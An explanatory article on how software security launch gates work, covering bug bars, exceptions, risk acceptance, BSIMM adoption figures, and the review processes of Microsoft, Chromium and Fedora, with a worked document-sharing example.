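# How product security launch gates decide between blocking and accepting risk

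## What a security launch gate is

A security launch gate is a check that a software product must pass before release to users. A reviewer compares the product with a set of security requirements, and someone with the authority to decide then approves the release, holds it, or approves it with conditions. Most large companies with a software security team have some form of gate, though many don't enforce it.

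A hard case might begin a week before a company launches a document-sharing service, when a security reviewer notices that a customer can open another customer's files by changing a few digits in a web address. The engineers agree that the flaw is real, but the permission checks are in the wrong part of the system, and moving them will take six weeks.

The company can block the launch, delaying it by at least five weeks. It can look for a smaller fix that fits into seven days, perhaps launching without the sharing feature. It can ship on the condition that it admits only two hundred invited customers, logs every time someone opens a file, and commits to the full repair by a fixed date. If the reviewer and the product manager can't agree on any of these, they can escalate the decision to someone senior to both. The company can also ship and say nothing, which is roughly what happens by default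 where there is no gate.

SAFECode (2018), an industry group that publishes guidance on secure development, describes a final security review that checks whether the team has met its security requirements. If it has, the product ships. Otherwise, managers have to meet and decide what to do, which is the hardest part of the process.

### The terms

A *finding* is a security flaw or an unmet security requirement that the reviewer discovers. The reviewer gives it a *severity*, a rating on a fixed scale of how much harm the flaw could do if an attacker used it. In SAFECode's examples, a flaw that lets an attacker gain extra privileges on a network-facing server would rate as critical, while one that forces a user to restart a single application might rate as low. Some companies also set a *bug bar*, meaning they decide in advance which severities engineers must fix before release. A finding over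 the bar is a *blocker*, which stops the release until the engineers fix it or someone grants an exception.

An *exception* is documented permission to depart from a stated security requirement, normally for a limited time. *Risk acceptance* is an authorised person's decision to live with the risk that remains. Either can occur without the other, though people often use the terms interchangeably, and in the document-sharing case a single form might well record both.

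A release can need an exception to the rules even when there is almost no risk to accept. Suppose the rules require a penetration test, a staged attack by hired testers, before every release, but no tester is free until next month and the release only changes the colour of a button. A product can also meet every requirement and still ship with a dozen minor flaws that fall below the bug bar. It needs no exception, but someone should have agreed to accept those flaws.

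The Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), a long-running study of what companies' software security teams do, lists enforcing a gate and signing off on risk as separate activities. The descriptions here come from *OWASP Building Security In Maturity Model*, a copy on the Russian compliance service SECURITM. Under the first activity, every project must either meet an established measure or obtain an exception through a defined process, and the company tracks all exceptions. Under the second, a risk owner signs off on the state of all software before release, and may have to acknowledge unfixed critical vulnerabilities or skipped security steps. The description specifies that "informal or uninformed risk acceptance alone isn't a security sign-off."

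The distinction between granting an exception and accepting a risk matters because different people are competent to make each decision. A security team knows whether a rule can be relaxed. But any loss would fall on the business that runs the product and on its customers, so someone from that business should accept the risk. A company that records only exceptions can end up with many approvals and nobody who has agreed to be accountable if, for example, a stranger reads a customer's documents.

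In the same case, logging every access and restricting the launch to invited customers are *compensating controls*, substitute measures that lower the risk while the required one is missing. *Residual risk is* the risk that remains after all fixes and safeguards are in place, and the *risk owner* is the named person who answers for it once someone has accepted it. The *exception register* is the central list of exceptions, with their owners, reasons and expiry dates. A *sign-off* is a named person's recorded statement that a release may go ahead. *Escalation* means passing an unresolved dispute to someone with more authority, and a *veto* is the power to stop a launch that others want.

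### From boxed releases to continuous ones

The best-known early gate was Microsoft's. In the early 2000s, home computers were coming online in large numbers and malicious software was spreading among them. Microsoft began an initiative called Trustworthy Computing in January 2002, which led to the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) in 2004. According to Microsoft, the SDL started as a fairly small set of requirements for each phase of development, at a time when teams finished one phase before starting the next. It came with a few tools that could detect a short list of known problems. Products came out every two to three years, and a final security review before release confirmed that the team had followed the practices.

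A single six-week review suited products with a three-year release cycle, because it took up only about 4% of the cycle and teams could plan for it. At an online service that ships a new version every day, the same review would hold back about forty releases, most of them with nothing wrong. So companies moved many of the checks into the pipeline, the automated steps that turn a programmer's change into running software.

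In 2024 Microsoft described its version of this as "continuous SDL". Tools such as CodeQL, which analyses code without running it, feed data into a compliance engine. The engine triggers action when a requirement is unmet and stores the data as evidence, so that people can later check why a requirement counted as met. Microsoft reports that teams in pilot deployments of CodeQL resolved 92% of the resulting action items in good time. The company also revises the requirements, and in 2023 it added six, retired six and made major changes to nineteen. It concedes that some controls may never be fully automatic.

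A gate can be a written criterion or an automated check rather than a meeting. The payment card industry's standard for secure software development, in a copy from SECURITM, allows teams that work in short cycles to include the security check in their criteria for finished work. An automated gate still has a risk owner, who decides earlier and for many releases at once. Under BSIMM's description of sign-off, that person can approve a set of acceptance criteria once and let the pipeline apply them to each release, provided that someone keeps verifying that the criteria are still right and the automation still works.

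Few firms have automated the governance of their software lifecycle. Black Duck's *BSIMM14 Report* (2023) announced 60% growth in this activity in a year, but only to eight firms out of 130, presumably from five the year before. A later scorecard, in Black Duck's *Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM)*, lists eleven firms out of 121. In the same scorecard, 106 of the 121 use automated tools to review code. So tools detect many of the flaws, but people at most of these companies still decide what to do about them. The tools might miss the document-sharing flaw altogether, since a scanner has no obvious way to determine which customer a file belongs to.

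### How many companies have one

BSIMM is also the main source of numbers on launch gates. It began in 2008 with nine companies, and its assessors record what companies do rather than prescribe what they should do. The latest edition, Black Duck's *BSIMM16 Report* (2026), covers 111 organisations. Black Duck (2026), the security company that runs the study, said in its announcement that these organisations have about 223,700 developers, who produce about 91,200 applications. That is an average of more than 800 applications per organisation, which helps explain the demand for automatic checks.

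Three of the activities in the study bear directly on gates.

| Edition | Firms | Have security checkpoints | Enforce them and track exceptions | Require sign-off before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSIMM14 (2023) | 130 | 118 (91%) | 71 (55%) | 77 (59%) |
| BSIMM15 | 121 | 109 (90%) | 72 (60%) | 69 (57%) |
| BSIMM16 (2026) | 111 | 100 (90%) | 71 (64%) | 62 (56%) |

The counts for the two earlier editions come from Black Duck's published scorecards. The BSIMM16 counts are less well documented, but they are consistent with the official total of 111 and closely follow the earlier pattern.

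Nine firms in ten have a checkpoint, but that figure overstates how many have a launch gate. Under the definition in Black Duck's 2023 report, "the conditions need not be enforced at this stage", so a security team can get credit for a checkpoint by collecting test results before each release and giving an opinion on them, without trying to stop anything. Such a check isn't a launch gate, because a product can fail it and still ship. The number of firms credited with enforcing their checkpoints is a better measure. In the BSIMM16 counts, at least 29 of the 100 firms with checkpoints lack that credit.

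The same definition recommends a gradual approach, in which a company first makes the conditions known and starts enforcing them once most teams can already pass, but a good share of firms seem to have stopped before enforcement. If they were only moving gradually, the gap between having checkpoints and enforcing them would close as programmes matured. Black Duck's 2023 data allow a rough test, because 49 of the firms had been assessed at least twice, with an average of 33.5 months between the first and second assessments. Over that time, the number with checkpoints rose from 42 to 45, and the number enforcing them rose from 21 to 25. The same firms could evidently change when they wanted to, since the number with programmes of security champions, who are developers with extra security training inside ordinary teams, rose from 13 to 37.

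In the enforcement column, the share of firms rose from 55% to 64% across three editions because the pool shrank. The number of firms enforcing gates barely moved, from 71 to 72 and back to 71. Companies join and leave every year, and Black Duck drops those whose data have gone stale, so the increase may only mean that firms without enforcement were more likely to leave. Enforcement probably has grown over a longer period. *Exploring the Shift in Security Responsibility*, by Weir, Migues and Williams, found that 88% of companies in BSIMM assessments from 2015 to 2020 had identified gates but only 43% enforced them. Black Duck's 2023 report also listed enforcement among the ten activities with the largest recent growth, and linked the increase to automation in the pipeline.

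Enforcement also varies by industry far more than the existence of checkpoints does. In the 2023 data, 80% to 95% of firms in each industry had checkpoints, but the share of firms that enforced them ranged from 75% in financial technology to 20% in healthcare, where the 20% represents only two of ten firms.

Sign-off is even rarer in the latest edition. At least nine firms get credit for enforcing their checkpoints but not for requiring a sign-off. These firms apply the rule and track exceptions to it, but the assessors did not find a company-wide process for risk acceptance, in which a risk owner accepts the risk that remains.

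The participants are not a random sample of software companies. Weir and colleagues explain that a company must have a software security group to take part, and at least 55 of the participants publicly named by the time of their study were among the world's 2,000 largest public companies. In the 2023 edition, 73% of the firms were North American. Participation is also voluntary. Black Duck's *The standard for AppSec maturity* markets the assessment as a way for a company to benchmark its programme, and an interviewee in BetaNews' *How BSIMM improves security by letting developers compare security practices* spoke of a "nominal cost" for being measured. Each assessment takes about one consultant-month, according to Weir, Migues and colleagues (2021). Companies that volunteer for this presumably take security more seriously than most, so the share of all software makers with an enforced gate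 is likely lower than 64%, possibly much lower.

Assessors interview people inside the company and give credit for an activity only if it covers enough of the organisation, is formal enough to repeat and goes deep enough to affect the risk. A company that enforces its gate on half its products may therefore get no credit for enforcement, and such companies must account for some of the gap between the number that have a checkpoint and the number that enforce it. Credit for enforcement also doesn't show how many launches the gate has held or how many exceptions the company has granted, so a firm that discusses every finding and then always grants an exception could get the same credit as one that blocks one launch in ten.

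Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time, now face a similar decision. When a test finds a dangerous capability or a weak safeguard shortly before a planned release, someone has to hold the model back, restrict it or accept the risk. They often decide under a safety framework, the developer's published rules on which capabilities require which safeguards. Unlike the people in the document-sharing case, they may not know how long the fix will take.

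## Deciding beforehand which flaws block a launch

Before a reviewer looks at any product, a company should decide which launches get a full review, because few security teams have time to examine them all. It should also decide how severe a flaw must be to block a launch. Otherwise, people will negotiate the threshold in the last week, when everyone is tired and the launch date is public.

### Which launches get a full review

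The simplest method is a short questionnaire. In Microsoft's *Phase 1*, a guide to starting a project under the SDL, the answers determine whether the SDL applies to the project. Projects it covers get a security advisor, who stays until the final review, and the rest are exempt from the security requirements. In a simplified guide for other companies, Microsoft (2010) recommended applying the SDL to any application that runs in a business, handles personal or other sensitive information, or regularly communicates over a network. Microsoft acknowledged that listing the applications that don't qualify might be easier.

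A yes-or-no test does little to ration reviewers' time if nearly everything qualifies. GitLab, which makes a platform for storing and building code, uses scores instead in its draft *Security Review Framework*. A product team first answers twelve yes-or-no questions, such as whether the feature handles customers' credentials or needs new cloud infrastructure. If every answer is no, the team checks its own work. Any yes brings in either the security team for design and code or the one for infrastructure, and leads to a scored questionnaire.

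Suppose the document-sharing service were a GitLab feature. It works directly with customers' data, which scores 4 out of 4. It is open to every logged-in user, which scores 4 out of 5. It connects to a new service outside the application's existing trust boundary, which scores 3 out of 4, and it is a new feature rather than an improvement, which scores 3 out of 3. The total is 14, which makes it high risk. GitLab treats scores below 8 as low risk, 8 to 11 as medium, 12 to 14 as high and 15 or more as critical.

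The sum also includes the launch tier, which depends on the announcements planned for the release. If the marketing department plans a modest "Tier 2" announcement, the feature gains one point, which raises its total to 15 and makes it critical. (The biggest launches are Tier 0 and add 3 points.) The code hasn't changed, but the security team must now model the threats to the whole feature rather than only to the change, and its target for the design review doubles from 5 days to 10. The extra point is defensible, because a more visible launch probably attracts more attackers. But if a product manager decides on the announcement late, the review may no longer fit the schedule, especially as GitLab starts counting the days only when the next development milestone begins.

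The larger weakness is that the product team answers the questions. Without the announcement, the same feature scores 14. If the team scores data, exposure and architecture one step lower each, the total falls to 11, or medium risk, and the team then reviews its own feature with a checklist and some automatic scanners. Each lower score could be an honest mistake. A feature "available to all authenticated users" scores 4 for exposure, while one behind role permissions "but widely used" scores 3. The draft doesn't require the security team to check the answers behind a medium score. Microsoft at least attached a penalty to its questionnaire. Under its *Phase 5*, a 2012 guide to the release stage, a team that claims to be outside the SDL when the evidence shows otherwise immediately fails the final review, and the matter goes to executives.

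Adding the scores together also lets a low score offset a high one. An internal tool that reads customers' credentials would be a valuable target for an attacker, but it could score 4 for data, 1 for exposure, 2 for architecture and 3 for implementation. Its total of 10 would put it well within the self-service range.

GitLab also lists a dimension for past security issues, worth 0 to 5 points, but leaves it out of the published sum. This may be an oversight, as nothing else in the draft uses the number. Including it would move a feature with 10 points and the worst possible history from medium straight to critical.

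The scheme is still in a dry run, and GitLab directs teams that need a review to its existing process. GitLab has no exception workflow yet for a feature that ships without its review, but it intends to add one before reviews become mandatory. It will need the workflow soon after that, because a single point can easily add days to a review.

### Microsoft's bug bar

Reviewers use a product's review score to decide how closely to examine it, and the bug bar determines what happens to the flaws they find. The bug bar is set in advance, like the capability thresholds of frontier AI developers.

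Microsoft adopted its bug bar after trouble with a looser method called DREAD. Sullivan (2010), in *Add a Security Bug Bar to Microsoft Team Foundation Server 2010*, explained that the person reporting a flaw scored it from 1 to 10 on damage potential, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, then averaged the scores. To show how much scores could differ between people, he invented two colleagues who find the same flaw, which lets an attacker slip commands into a database through an administration page. The developer scores it 5, 10, 2, 1 and 1, for an average of 3.8, while the tester scores it 10 in all five categories.

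The scores differ partly because the tester knows more. The developer thinks the attack takes an expert, but the tester knows of free tools that automate it. She also recognizes that the few users he sees affected are administrators. But for damage potential, both give the same reason, that an attacker could read and alter the database, and he scores it 5 while she scores it 10. Sullivan concluded that the flaw would certainly get fixed if the tester found it first, but might well ship if the developer did.

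The bug bar replaces the scoring with a lookup. The person filing the flaw picks its effect from a list of six: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (someone can deny having done something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. They also record whether it affects a server or a user's own machine, along with details such as who could carry out the attack. They then look up the severity in a table, which lists it as Critical, Important, Moderate or Low. For example, a flaw that lets an attacker on the network run their own code on a server is Critical, or Important if the attacker must log in first.

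This removes much of the guesswork, but not all of it. The document-sharing flaw is information disclosure on a server, which Sullivan's table lists as Important if the attacker can find and read information anywhere on the system, but Moderate if they can only read it from known locations. A customer who changes digits in a web address could fit either description. Microsoft's *SDL Security Bug Bar (Sample)*, a fuller version with worked examples, lists the exposure of personal information such as email addresses and credit card numbers under Important. If the documents contain any, the reviewer can use that example to rate the flaw Important. A company writing its own bar should probably put more effort into the examples than into the definitions.

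Sullivan also showed how to build the lookup into a bug tracker, so that the person filing a flaw can't type in a severity. A team can set the general severity higher than the value from the bar, but not lower. But his template puts a flaw that nobody classifies below the bar, because the default effect is "Not a Security Bug" and a scope of "Not Applicable" produces a rating of Low.

Microsoft's rule is that once a team has set its bar, nobody may relax it, even as the release date approaches. Under Microsoft's guide to the start of a project, the team negotiates the bar, and the security advisor approves it and can make it stricter. Microsoft's reason was that people in the organisation are unlikely to understand a bar that keeps moving. Sullivan's was that an attacker doesn't care whether the team found the flaw a week before its deadline.

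Another good reason for the rule is that lowering the bar in the last week, so that only Critical flaws block, lets through every Important flaw at once, including those nobody has discussed. An exception lets through only one flaw, with a reason and a name attached. The rule therefore still allows a company to ship a flaw that is over the bar, provided somebody asks for an exception.

Microsoft's own texts set different standards for blocking a launch. In its current guidance, *Establish security standards, metrics, and governance*, the standard is now a deadline.

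| Text | Rule | Known flaws that can ship without an exception |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's simplified guide (November 2010) | As an example, no known critical or important flaws at release | Moderate and Low |
| Sullivan (March 2010) | Teams fix everything above Low before release | Low |
| Microsoft's *Phase 5* (2012) | No release passes with a known flaw rated Critical, Important, Moderate or Low | None |
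| Microsoft's current guidance | As an example, teams fix critical and important flaws within a set time | Any, until the deadline passes |

The two 2010 texts are easy to reconcile, since one is an example for other companies and the other is the standard for Microsoft's own teams. The 2012 wording is harder to take literally, because if even a Low flaw blocks a launch, the four levels make no difference at the gate and every rated flaw needs a fix or an exception. Microsoft did allow releases with exceptions when the advisor and the team reached a compromise, so how strict the bar was would depend on how freely advisors granted exceptions.

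The current wording is the most permissive. If a company gives its teams 30 days to fix critical flaws, a team that finds one the day before launch can ship the next morning and still comply. A deadline makes sense for an online service that releases several times a day and has no single launch to hold. A company that copies this wording for a launch gate still needs a separate rule about which flaws block a launch. Microsoft also recommends maintaining the bar as threats change, so "never relaxed" still allows a company to tighten it. Tightening the bar can immediately put existing products out of compliance, which Microsoft gives as one reason to have temporary exceptions.

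### Chromium's levels and release blocks

Chromium, the open-source project on which Google builds its Chrome browser, publishes both deadlines for fixing flaws that users already have and rules for blocking releases that would bring them new ones.

Chrome runs the contents of a web page in a process called the renderer, usually inside a sandbox that restricts what the code can access on the rest of the computer. The ratings in Chromium's *Severity Guidelines for Security Issues* depend largely on how much access a flaw gives an attacker beyond the renderer.

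| Level | What an attacker can do | Example | Target for the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical (S0) | Read or write anything on the computer that the user could | A web page reads any local file | Reaches all users in under 30 days |
| High (S1) | Act as another website or read its data | An attacker runs code inside the sandbox | Reaches all users in under 60 days |
| Medium (S2) | Read or change limited information, or assist another attack | A page reads the complete browsing history | Current stable version, or the next if the fix is complicated |
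| Low (S3) | Little, because of extreme mitigating factors or very limited scope | A page reads a limited part of the browsing history | None; the fix normally waits for a later version |

If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, the target is 7 days or less, whatever its severity.

A flaw's rating normally drops one level if the attack depends on unusual behaviour by the user or works only while the browser is shutting down. A flaw that can be exploited only during shutdown can never rate higher than High. If no realistic user could be persuaded to take the necessary steps, the flaw doesn't count as a security bug. The number of people affected doesn't change the rating, so a Critical flaw that exists only on Linux is still Critical. Under Microsoft's sample bar, by contrast, a flaw often gets a lower rating if it appears only in a special configuration, defined there as one reaching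 less than 10% of users.

New versions of Chrome pass through a dev channel and a beta channel, each with a limited audience, before they reach the stable channel that most people use. According to Chromium's *Security Fields, Hotlists, and Issue Access / Visibility*, software automatically blocks the stable release if new code introduces a High or Medium security flaw. A new Critical flaw blocks the beta release, and therefore the stable one too, but the version can still go to the dev channel.

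The automatic blocks cover only regressions, which are flaws that a new version would introduce. This makes sense because delaying version 150 doesn't protect people whose version 149 already has the same flaw. The 30- and 60-day targets cover those existing flaws. The software also removes a block if the flaw can't affect anyone using Chrome's default settings, so a team can often keep its launch date by turning the feature off. Turning the feature on for only a few people doesn't remove the block, because Chromium treats a feature enabled for even 1% of users as affecting users.

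Chromium's *Release Blockers* covers bugs of every kind and is easy to confuse with the security rules because it uses the same four severity labels. In this policy, severity means the impact on someone who runs into the bug, so videos that fail to play count as High. Engineers weigh severity against the share of users affected, and a Medium bug that affects fewer than 5% of users doesn't block any release. Under the security rules, a new Medium flaw blocks the stable release no matter how few people it affects.

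Anyone on the Chromium team can add or remove a blocking label if they explain why, but the release managers have the final say. Under Chromium's policy, people should add the label when in doubt, but not to get someone to look at a bug. A flaw can also keep its High rating but no longer block a release if a release manager writes down a reason. In Fedora, a version of Linux, testers, developers and release engineers decide jointly which flaws block a release.

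### Disputes over severity

Once a company has decided how severe a flaw must be to block a launch, a team that wants to ship gains little by arguing about whether it may do so, and does better to argue that the flaw is less severe.

In the document-sharing case, the product manager might argue that the flaw is only Moderate because an attacker needs an account and would have to guess which digits lead to a real file. Microsoft's general definitions offer some support for this, since a flaw is Moderate if something like a login requirement significantly reduces its impact. But a flaw is Important if it could compromise the confidentiality of user data, which this one clearly could. If the bar blocks Critical and Important flaws and the product manager wins the argument, the launch goes ahead on time with the flaw unfixed, and no one has to file an exception or get a risk owner to accept the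 risk.

Outside researchers have the opposite incentive. For example, Google pays more for reports of Chrome flaws with greater impact. *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the base reward for a memory corruption flaw is now $2,000 and the largest rewards are $20,000. When a researcher rates a flaw High and the developer rates it Low, the researcher may be right, but both have a stake in the rating.

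Chromium keeps both reporters and developers from setting a flaw's severity rating. In Chromium's *Security Shepherd*, the person on duty to sort incoming reports sets the severity by their own judgment of the consequences, regardless of the reporter's assessment. *You’ve just been assigned a security bug…* tells developers not to change the severity themselves but to take any disagreement to the security team.

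This gives the shepherds a lot of influence, but they have little time. Two are on shift, and the project receives hundreds of reports a week, most of them invalid. Chromium tells them to close a report if they are in doubt, and not to try to reproduce flaws they have rated Low. After 30 days at Low, a flaw doesn't need a developer assigned to it. If the shepherds mistakenly rate a flaw High, somebody will be annoyed enough to get the rating corrected, but a flaw they wrongly rate Low could keep that rating for years.

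Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes how the Chrome team uses Gemini to find, sort and patch flaws. Chrome 149 and 150 fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 stable releases combined, according to Help Net Security's *AI takes on a bigger role in finding Chrome vulnerabilities* (2026). Security Affairs' *Google AI Supercharges Chrome Security, Fixing 1,072 Bugs* reports that a person used to take 5 to 30 minutes to sort each report, so sorting 1,072 by hand would take roughly 90 to 540 hours. The automated system now also assigns severity. It has no stake in a launch date or bounty, but a vague guideline could lead it to repeat the same wrong rating hundreds of times.

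Downgrading a flaw's severity is sometimes right. In 2007, soon after the release of Windows Vista, Michael Howard of Microsoft's security engineering group argued that the company's response centre was rating Vista flaws too severely. Vista had defences that Windows XP lacked, so in his view the same flaw could deserve a lower rating there. Computerworld's *Microsoft guru wants Vista bugs rated less serious* reported that Howard thought the centre preferred to err on the side of getting people to install updates. The dispute concerned updates, but a team with a launch-blocking flaw could make the same argument.

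Chromium takes one of Chrome's defences into account when it rates the severity of flaws. The defence, MiraclePtr, prevents attackers from exploiting a common type of memory error, in which a program uses memory it has already released. An older version of Chromium's guidelines lowered a flaw's severity by one level if MiraclePtr protected against it, and the newer version no longer treats such a flaw as a security issue. This is safer than arguing about a flaw in the last week before a launch, because the rule covers a whole class of flaws and existed before any particular launch. A testing tool reports whether the protection applies, so the rating doesn't depend on the developer's confidence.

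Other limits cap how far a rating can fall. Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, lets mitigating circumstances lower a rating by one level. Microsoft's current scale for Windows is stricter in one respect, because a team can't rate an elevation of privilege below Important just because the user has to do something first. That argument is tempting, since a team can make almost any attack sound unlikely by listing enough of the steps the user has to take.

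The launch bar also has to name its severity scale, or people will argue at the end about which one to use. Averlon's *CVE-2026-14095*, a security vendor's page on a 2026 Chrome flaw, rates the flaw 9.6 out of 10 on CVSS, a widely used scoring system, which makes it Critical. Chromium rated it Low. The flaw could let an attacker who already controlled the renderer escape the sandbox, which Chromium would normally rate High, so there were presumably further mitigating factors. A company that builds its own browser on Chromium and bans "critical" flaws at launch would have to hold the release under the CVSS rating, but could ignore the flaw under Chromium's.

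A gate that checks flaws one at a time can allow a launch that should be blocked, even if each rating is accurate. Chromium rates a chain of bugs as Critical if together they let an attacker run code outside the sandbox, although each bug has a lower rating by itself. Similarly, three Medium flaws might each fall below the blocking threshold but be serious enough in combination to block the launch, and a reviewer will notice this only by looking at them together.

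## Running the final review before release

Once a company has a bug bar, someone has to check the finished product against it early enough for engineers to fix any problems found. Microsoft and Fedora have both published how they do this. At Microsoft, a security advisor works through a list of checks with the product team. Fedora decides in a meeting and publishes the minutes.

### Microsoft's Final Security Review

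The most detailed public account is Microsoft's 2012 guide to the release stage. It is now a historical document, and Microsoft warned readers at the time not to treat it as the exact process behind all its products. It is still complete enough for another company to follow.

The review should start four to six weeks before release. The security team assigned to the project runs it with help from the product team, and it takes from a few days to six weeks, depending on how many problems there are and how quickly the team can make changes. A six-week review that starts four weeks before the launch will end two weeks after it. In the document-sharing case, the repair alone takes six weeks, so the team could keep the launch date only if the review started six weeks before release and someone found the flaw on the first day.

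For this reason, the final review can't replace earlier ones. Under Microsoft's procedure, it can't begin until the team has completed its in-depth bug reviews, run all the required tools and reviewed its threat models, which are structured descriptions of how someone might attack the product and what would stop them. The team also has to hand over its records by a set date, or the review may finish late.

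The security advisor then checks again that the threat models are up to date and that the team has dealt with every known threat. This step has a good chance of catching the document-sharing flaw, because a threat model for a file-sharing service should include one customer opening another's files, and the advisor can ask which code prevents it.

The advisor also re-examines the flaws that the team deferred or rejected earlier in the project, and checks that the team applied the same minimum standard throughout. Otherwise, a team could clear its list by rejecting awkward flaws months before anyone from outside looked at them. Microsoft advises teams to keep rating flaws against the final standard as they go, because the advisor could otherwise reopen many of them during the review.

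The advisor then checks the results of the security tools, and the team may have to run the tools again if the advisor finds the results inaccurate. The advisor also rules on requests for exceptions and can grant one if the overall risk is tolerable. Most requests should arrive well before the review. Online services also needed a security score of B or above.

The review can end in three ways. A project passes if the team corrects every problem before release. It passes with exceptions if the team can't meet some requirement but reaches a compromise with the advisor, who lists the exceptions and certifies everything else. The team must then correct the listed problems in the next release. If the team and the advisor can't agree, the advisor can't approve the project, and the team must either fix what it can or escalate the dispute to senior management.

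Under Microsoft's procedure, a team fails immediately if it falsely claims to be outside the SDL, if it says it passed the review when it didn't and releases without sign-off, or if it doesn't document all the required information. If missing documentation carried a lighter penalty than lying, a team with something to hide would do better to lose the records.

The procedure had one large gap. A team had to meet the privacy requirements before any public release, including test versions, but Microsoft required the security review only before the final release. A service could therefore gain many customers during a long public beta without a security review.

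### What Microsoft describes today

Microsoft now describes mandatory checks and approvals in every phase of development. Someone other than the programmer who wrote it reviews new code, and automated tools check the code when it is submitted and again when the software is built. If the reviewer or the tools find a problem, the programmer has to fix it before submitting the code again.

Microsoft still runs a final review for new features and material changes. Smaller changes presumably go out once they pass the checks in the pipeline. Microsoft's *Learn how security and privacy reviews support secure deployment* describes the review as a set of tracked tasks, one for each requirement. A security manager and a privacy manager both verify that each task is complete. One task is to confirm that a new service is connected to the company's round-the-clock security monitoring. Another is to verify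 that any security exceptions found in testing have been "resolved", which could mean that engineers fixed them or only that someone approved them. This account doesn't include the four-to-six-week lead time or the three outcomes.

After the review, Microsoft releases a new version gradually, first to the development team, then to all employees, then to outside customers who have opted in, and finally to everyone. The reviews now come before customers get the software, which closes the gap for public betas. A gradual release limits how many people a missed flaw can affect, but it is probably better at catching crashes than security flaws. The document-sharing flaw wouldn't produce an error message for any of these groups, and the developers might learn of it only if someone tried changing the digits.

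### Fedora's blocker process

Fedora's process covers general release quality, so most of its blockers are unrelated to security. It is useful here because outsiders can see the outcome of each decision, which is rarely possible with a company's launch gate.

Each Fedora version has a beta release and a final release, with written criteria for both. Anyone can propose that a bug should block either release. Testers, developers and release engineers consider these proposals at public meetings, usually weekly. A few days before the planned release, they hold a go/no-go meeting to decide whether a build, called a release candidate, is fit to ship. Fedora requires at least three active participants. The chair tries for consensus and, if that fails, counts only the votes of the groups responsible for the release. Someone then has to record the reason for each decision clearly enough for a stranger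 to understand it two years later.

The groups reviewing a Fedora release first decide whether the bug violates the release criteria. One criterion bans known security flaws rated "important" or higher on the severity scale of Red Hat, Fedora's sponsor, unless an ordinary update can satisfactorily fix them. This allows many flaws through, since users can install updates. But an update can't repair an installation image that someone has already downloaded.

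Only after agreeing that there is a violation can the groups decide, separately, whether to ship anyway. Fedora recognises two grounds for an exception, which its participants call a waiver:

- Someone proposed the bug as a blocker five days or fewer before the go/no-go meeting. (An early Fedora draft allowed seven.)
- It may not be practical to fix the bug in a reasonable time, for example because it is too complex or there aren't enough people.

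Meeting either condition only makes a bug eligible. The groups can then consider several factors, to which Fedora assigns no weights. These include how visible the bug is, how severe its consequences are, how many users are likely to run into it, whether someone should have proposed it earlier, and whether the current version already has it. The groups can also consider how a delay would affect Fedora and the projects that build on it, whether people could use the time for other work, and whether the total delay to this version would become unacceptable.

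The document-sharing flaw would probably be eligible on both grounds. Fedora tends to hold its meeting about five days before the planned release, so a flaw found a week before launch would be found two days before the meeting, and the fix takes six weeks. But the consequences are severe, and because the service is new, holding the launch would keep anyone from being exposed to the flaw.

An exception normally postpones the block to the next milestone, which after a final release is usually the next version's beta. In April 2025, Fedora (2025) shipped version 42 with a bug in its package-management software because the intended fix was too big a change to make so late. The bug became an accepted blocker for the version 43 beta, and it was still unfixed when developers were preparing that beta.

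### The Fedora 44 meeting

Fedora 44 was already late when the groups met on 23 April 2026. Fedora's *F44 Final Go/No-Go meeting* (2026) records that a week earlier there were four accepted blockers, nobody proposed releasing with all four, and the release was a no-go. Fedora's *F44 Final Go/No-Go meeting #2* (2026) shows that by the second meeting there were three release candidates to choose from.

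The first bug on the agenda was that the installer did not enforce minimum sizes for the disk partitions a computer needs to start up. At 18:24 the group agreed that this violated the criteria, but noted that someone had proposed the bug very late and that it would probably consider an exception.

They then turned to Firefox. The oldest candidate contained version 149, and version 150 had just fixed 271 vulnerabilities. Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model made by Anthropic, had found them, according to LWN's *Brief items*. The day before, Williamson (2026) had asked in *Firefox 150 fixes 271 unspecified security issues (F44 blocker consideration)* whether the unfixed flaws should block the release. Nobody knew whether any of them was "important" on Red Hat's scale. One commenter pointed to a list from Mozilla with nothing rated above "high", but Williamson thought it covered different bugs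 because it was too short and credited the wrong people.

The group decided it was more sensible to assume that at least one of the 271 was important than that none was, so they accepted the bug as a blocker. A few minutes later they accepted a second bug, in a program called PackageKit, that could let someone with access to the computer run code with full administrator privileges. Only the newest candidate had fixes for both, so they dropped the other two.

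At 18:47 they returned to the installer bug, and in less than three minutes they granted it an exception on both grounds and made it a blocker for the Fedora 45 beta instead. They also granted an exception to one of the previous week's four blockers, because its fix depended on outside developers who couldn't commit to a date. At 19:17 they declared Fedora 44 ready to ship on 28 April, as planned.

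The Firefox bug could also have qualified for a last-minute exception, since it was only a day old. But blocking the older candidates caused almost no delay, because someone had already built one with the fixes. The installer bug was still marked as new, and waiting for a fix would probably have delayed the release again. A company can do the same by preparing a build with the fix before the meeting, even if nobody has yet agreed that the flaw is a blocker.

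Later that year, a security fix was one of the reasons a release was delayed. Fedora 45 missed its first date, 20 October, because there was no suitable release candidate, according to Linuxiac's *Fedora Linux 45 Delayed, New Release Date Set for October 27* (2026). On 22 October the groups declared another no-go. Goodtech's *Fedora 45* (2026) reports that one blocker arose because private keys were compromised at eMudhra, a company that issues the certificates browsers use to verify websites. The installation images needed an updated list of trusted certificates, or attackers might be able to impersonate websites to new users. There were three other accepted blockers, so the release might have been delayed even without the certificate problem. It came out on 3 November, according to David Both's *Fedora 45 Released Today* (2026).

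### Why Fedora asks two questions

If a group asks only whether a bug should stop the release, people who want to ship will dispute the violation, just as product teams dispute severity ratings. At the April meeting, people could agree that the installer didn't work properly and still ship the release.

The separation also affects later decisions. If the group had ruled that the installer bug met the criteria, the bug would no longer have been a blocker, and people could have cited the ruling when a similar bug came up. Because the group granted an exception instead, the criterion kept its meaning and the bug was due to block the next beta.

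At Fedora's *F43 Final Go/No-Go meeting* (2025), the group considered a flaw in an encryption library called mbedtls and found no violation, because nothing in Fedora's two main desktop versions used the vulnerable code. That decision was reasonable, but it did not make the flaw a blocker for the next release. If the group was wrong about which programs used the code, nothing in the process would automatically bring the flaw back for review.

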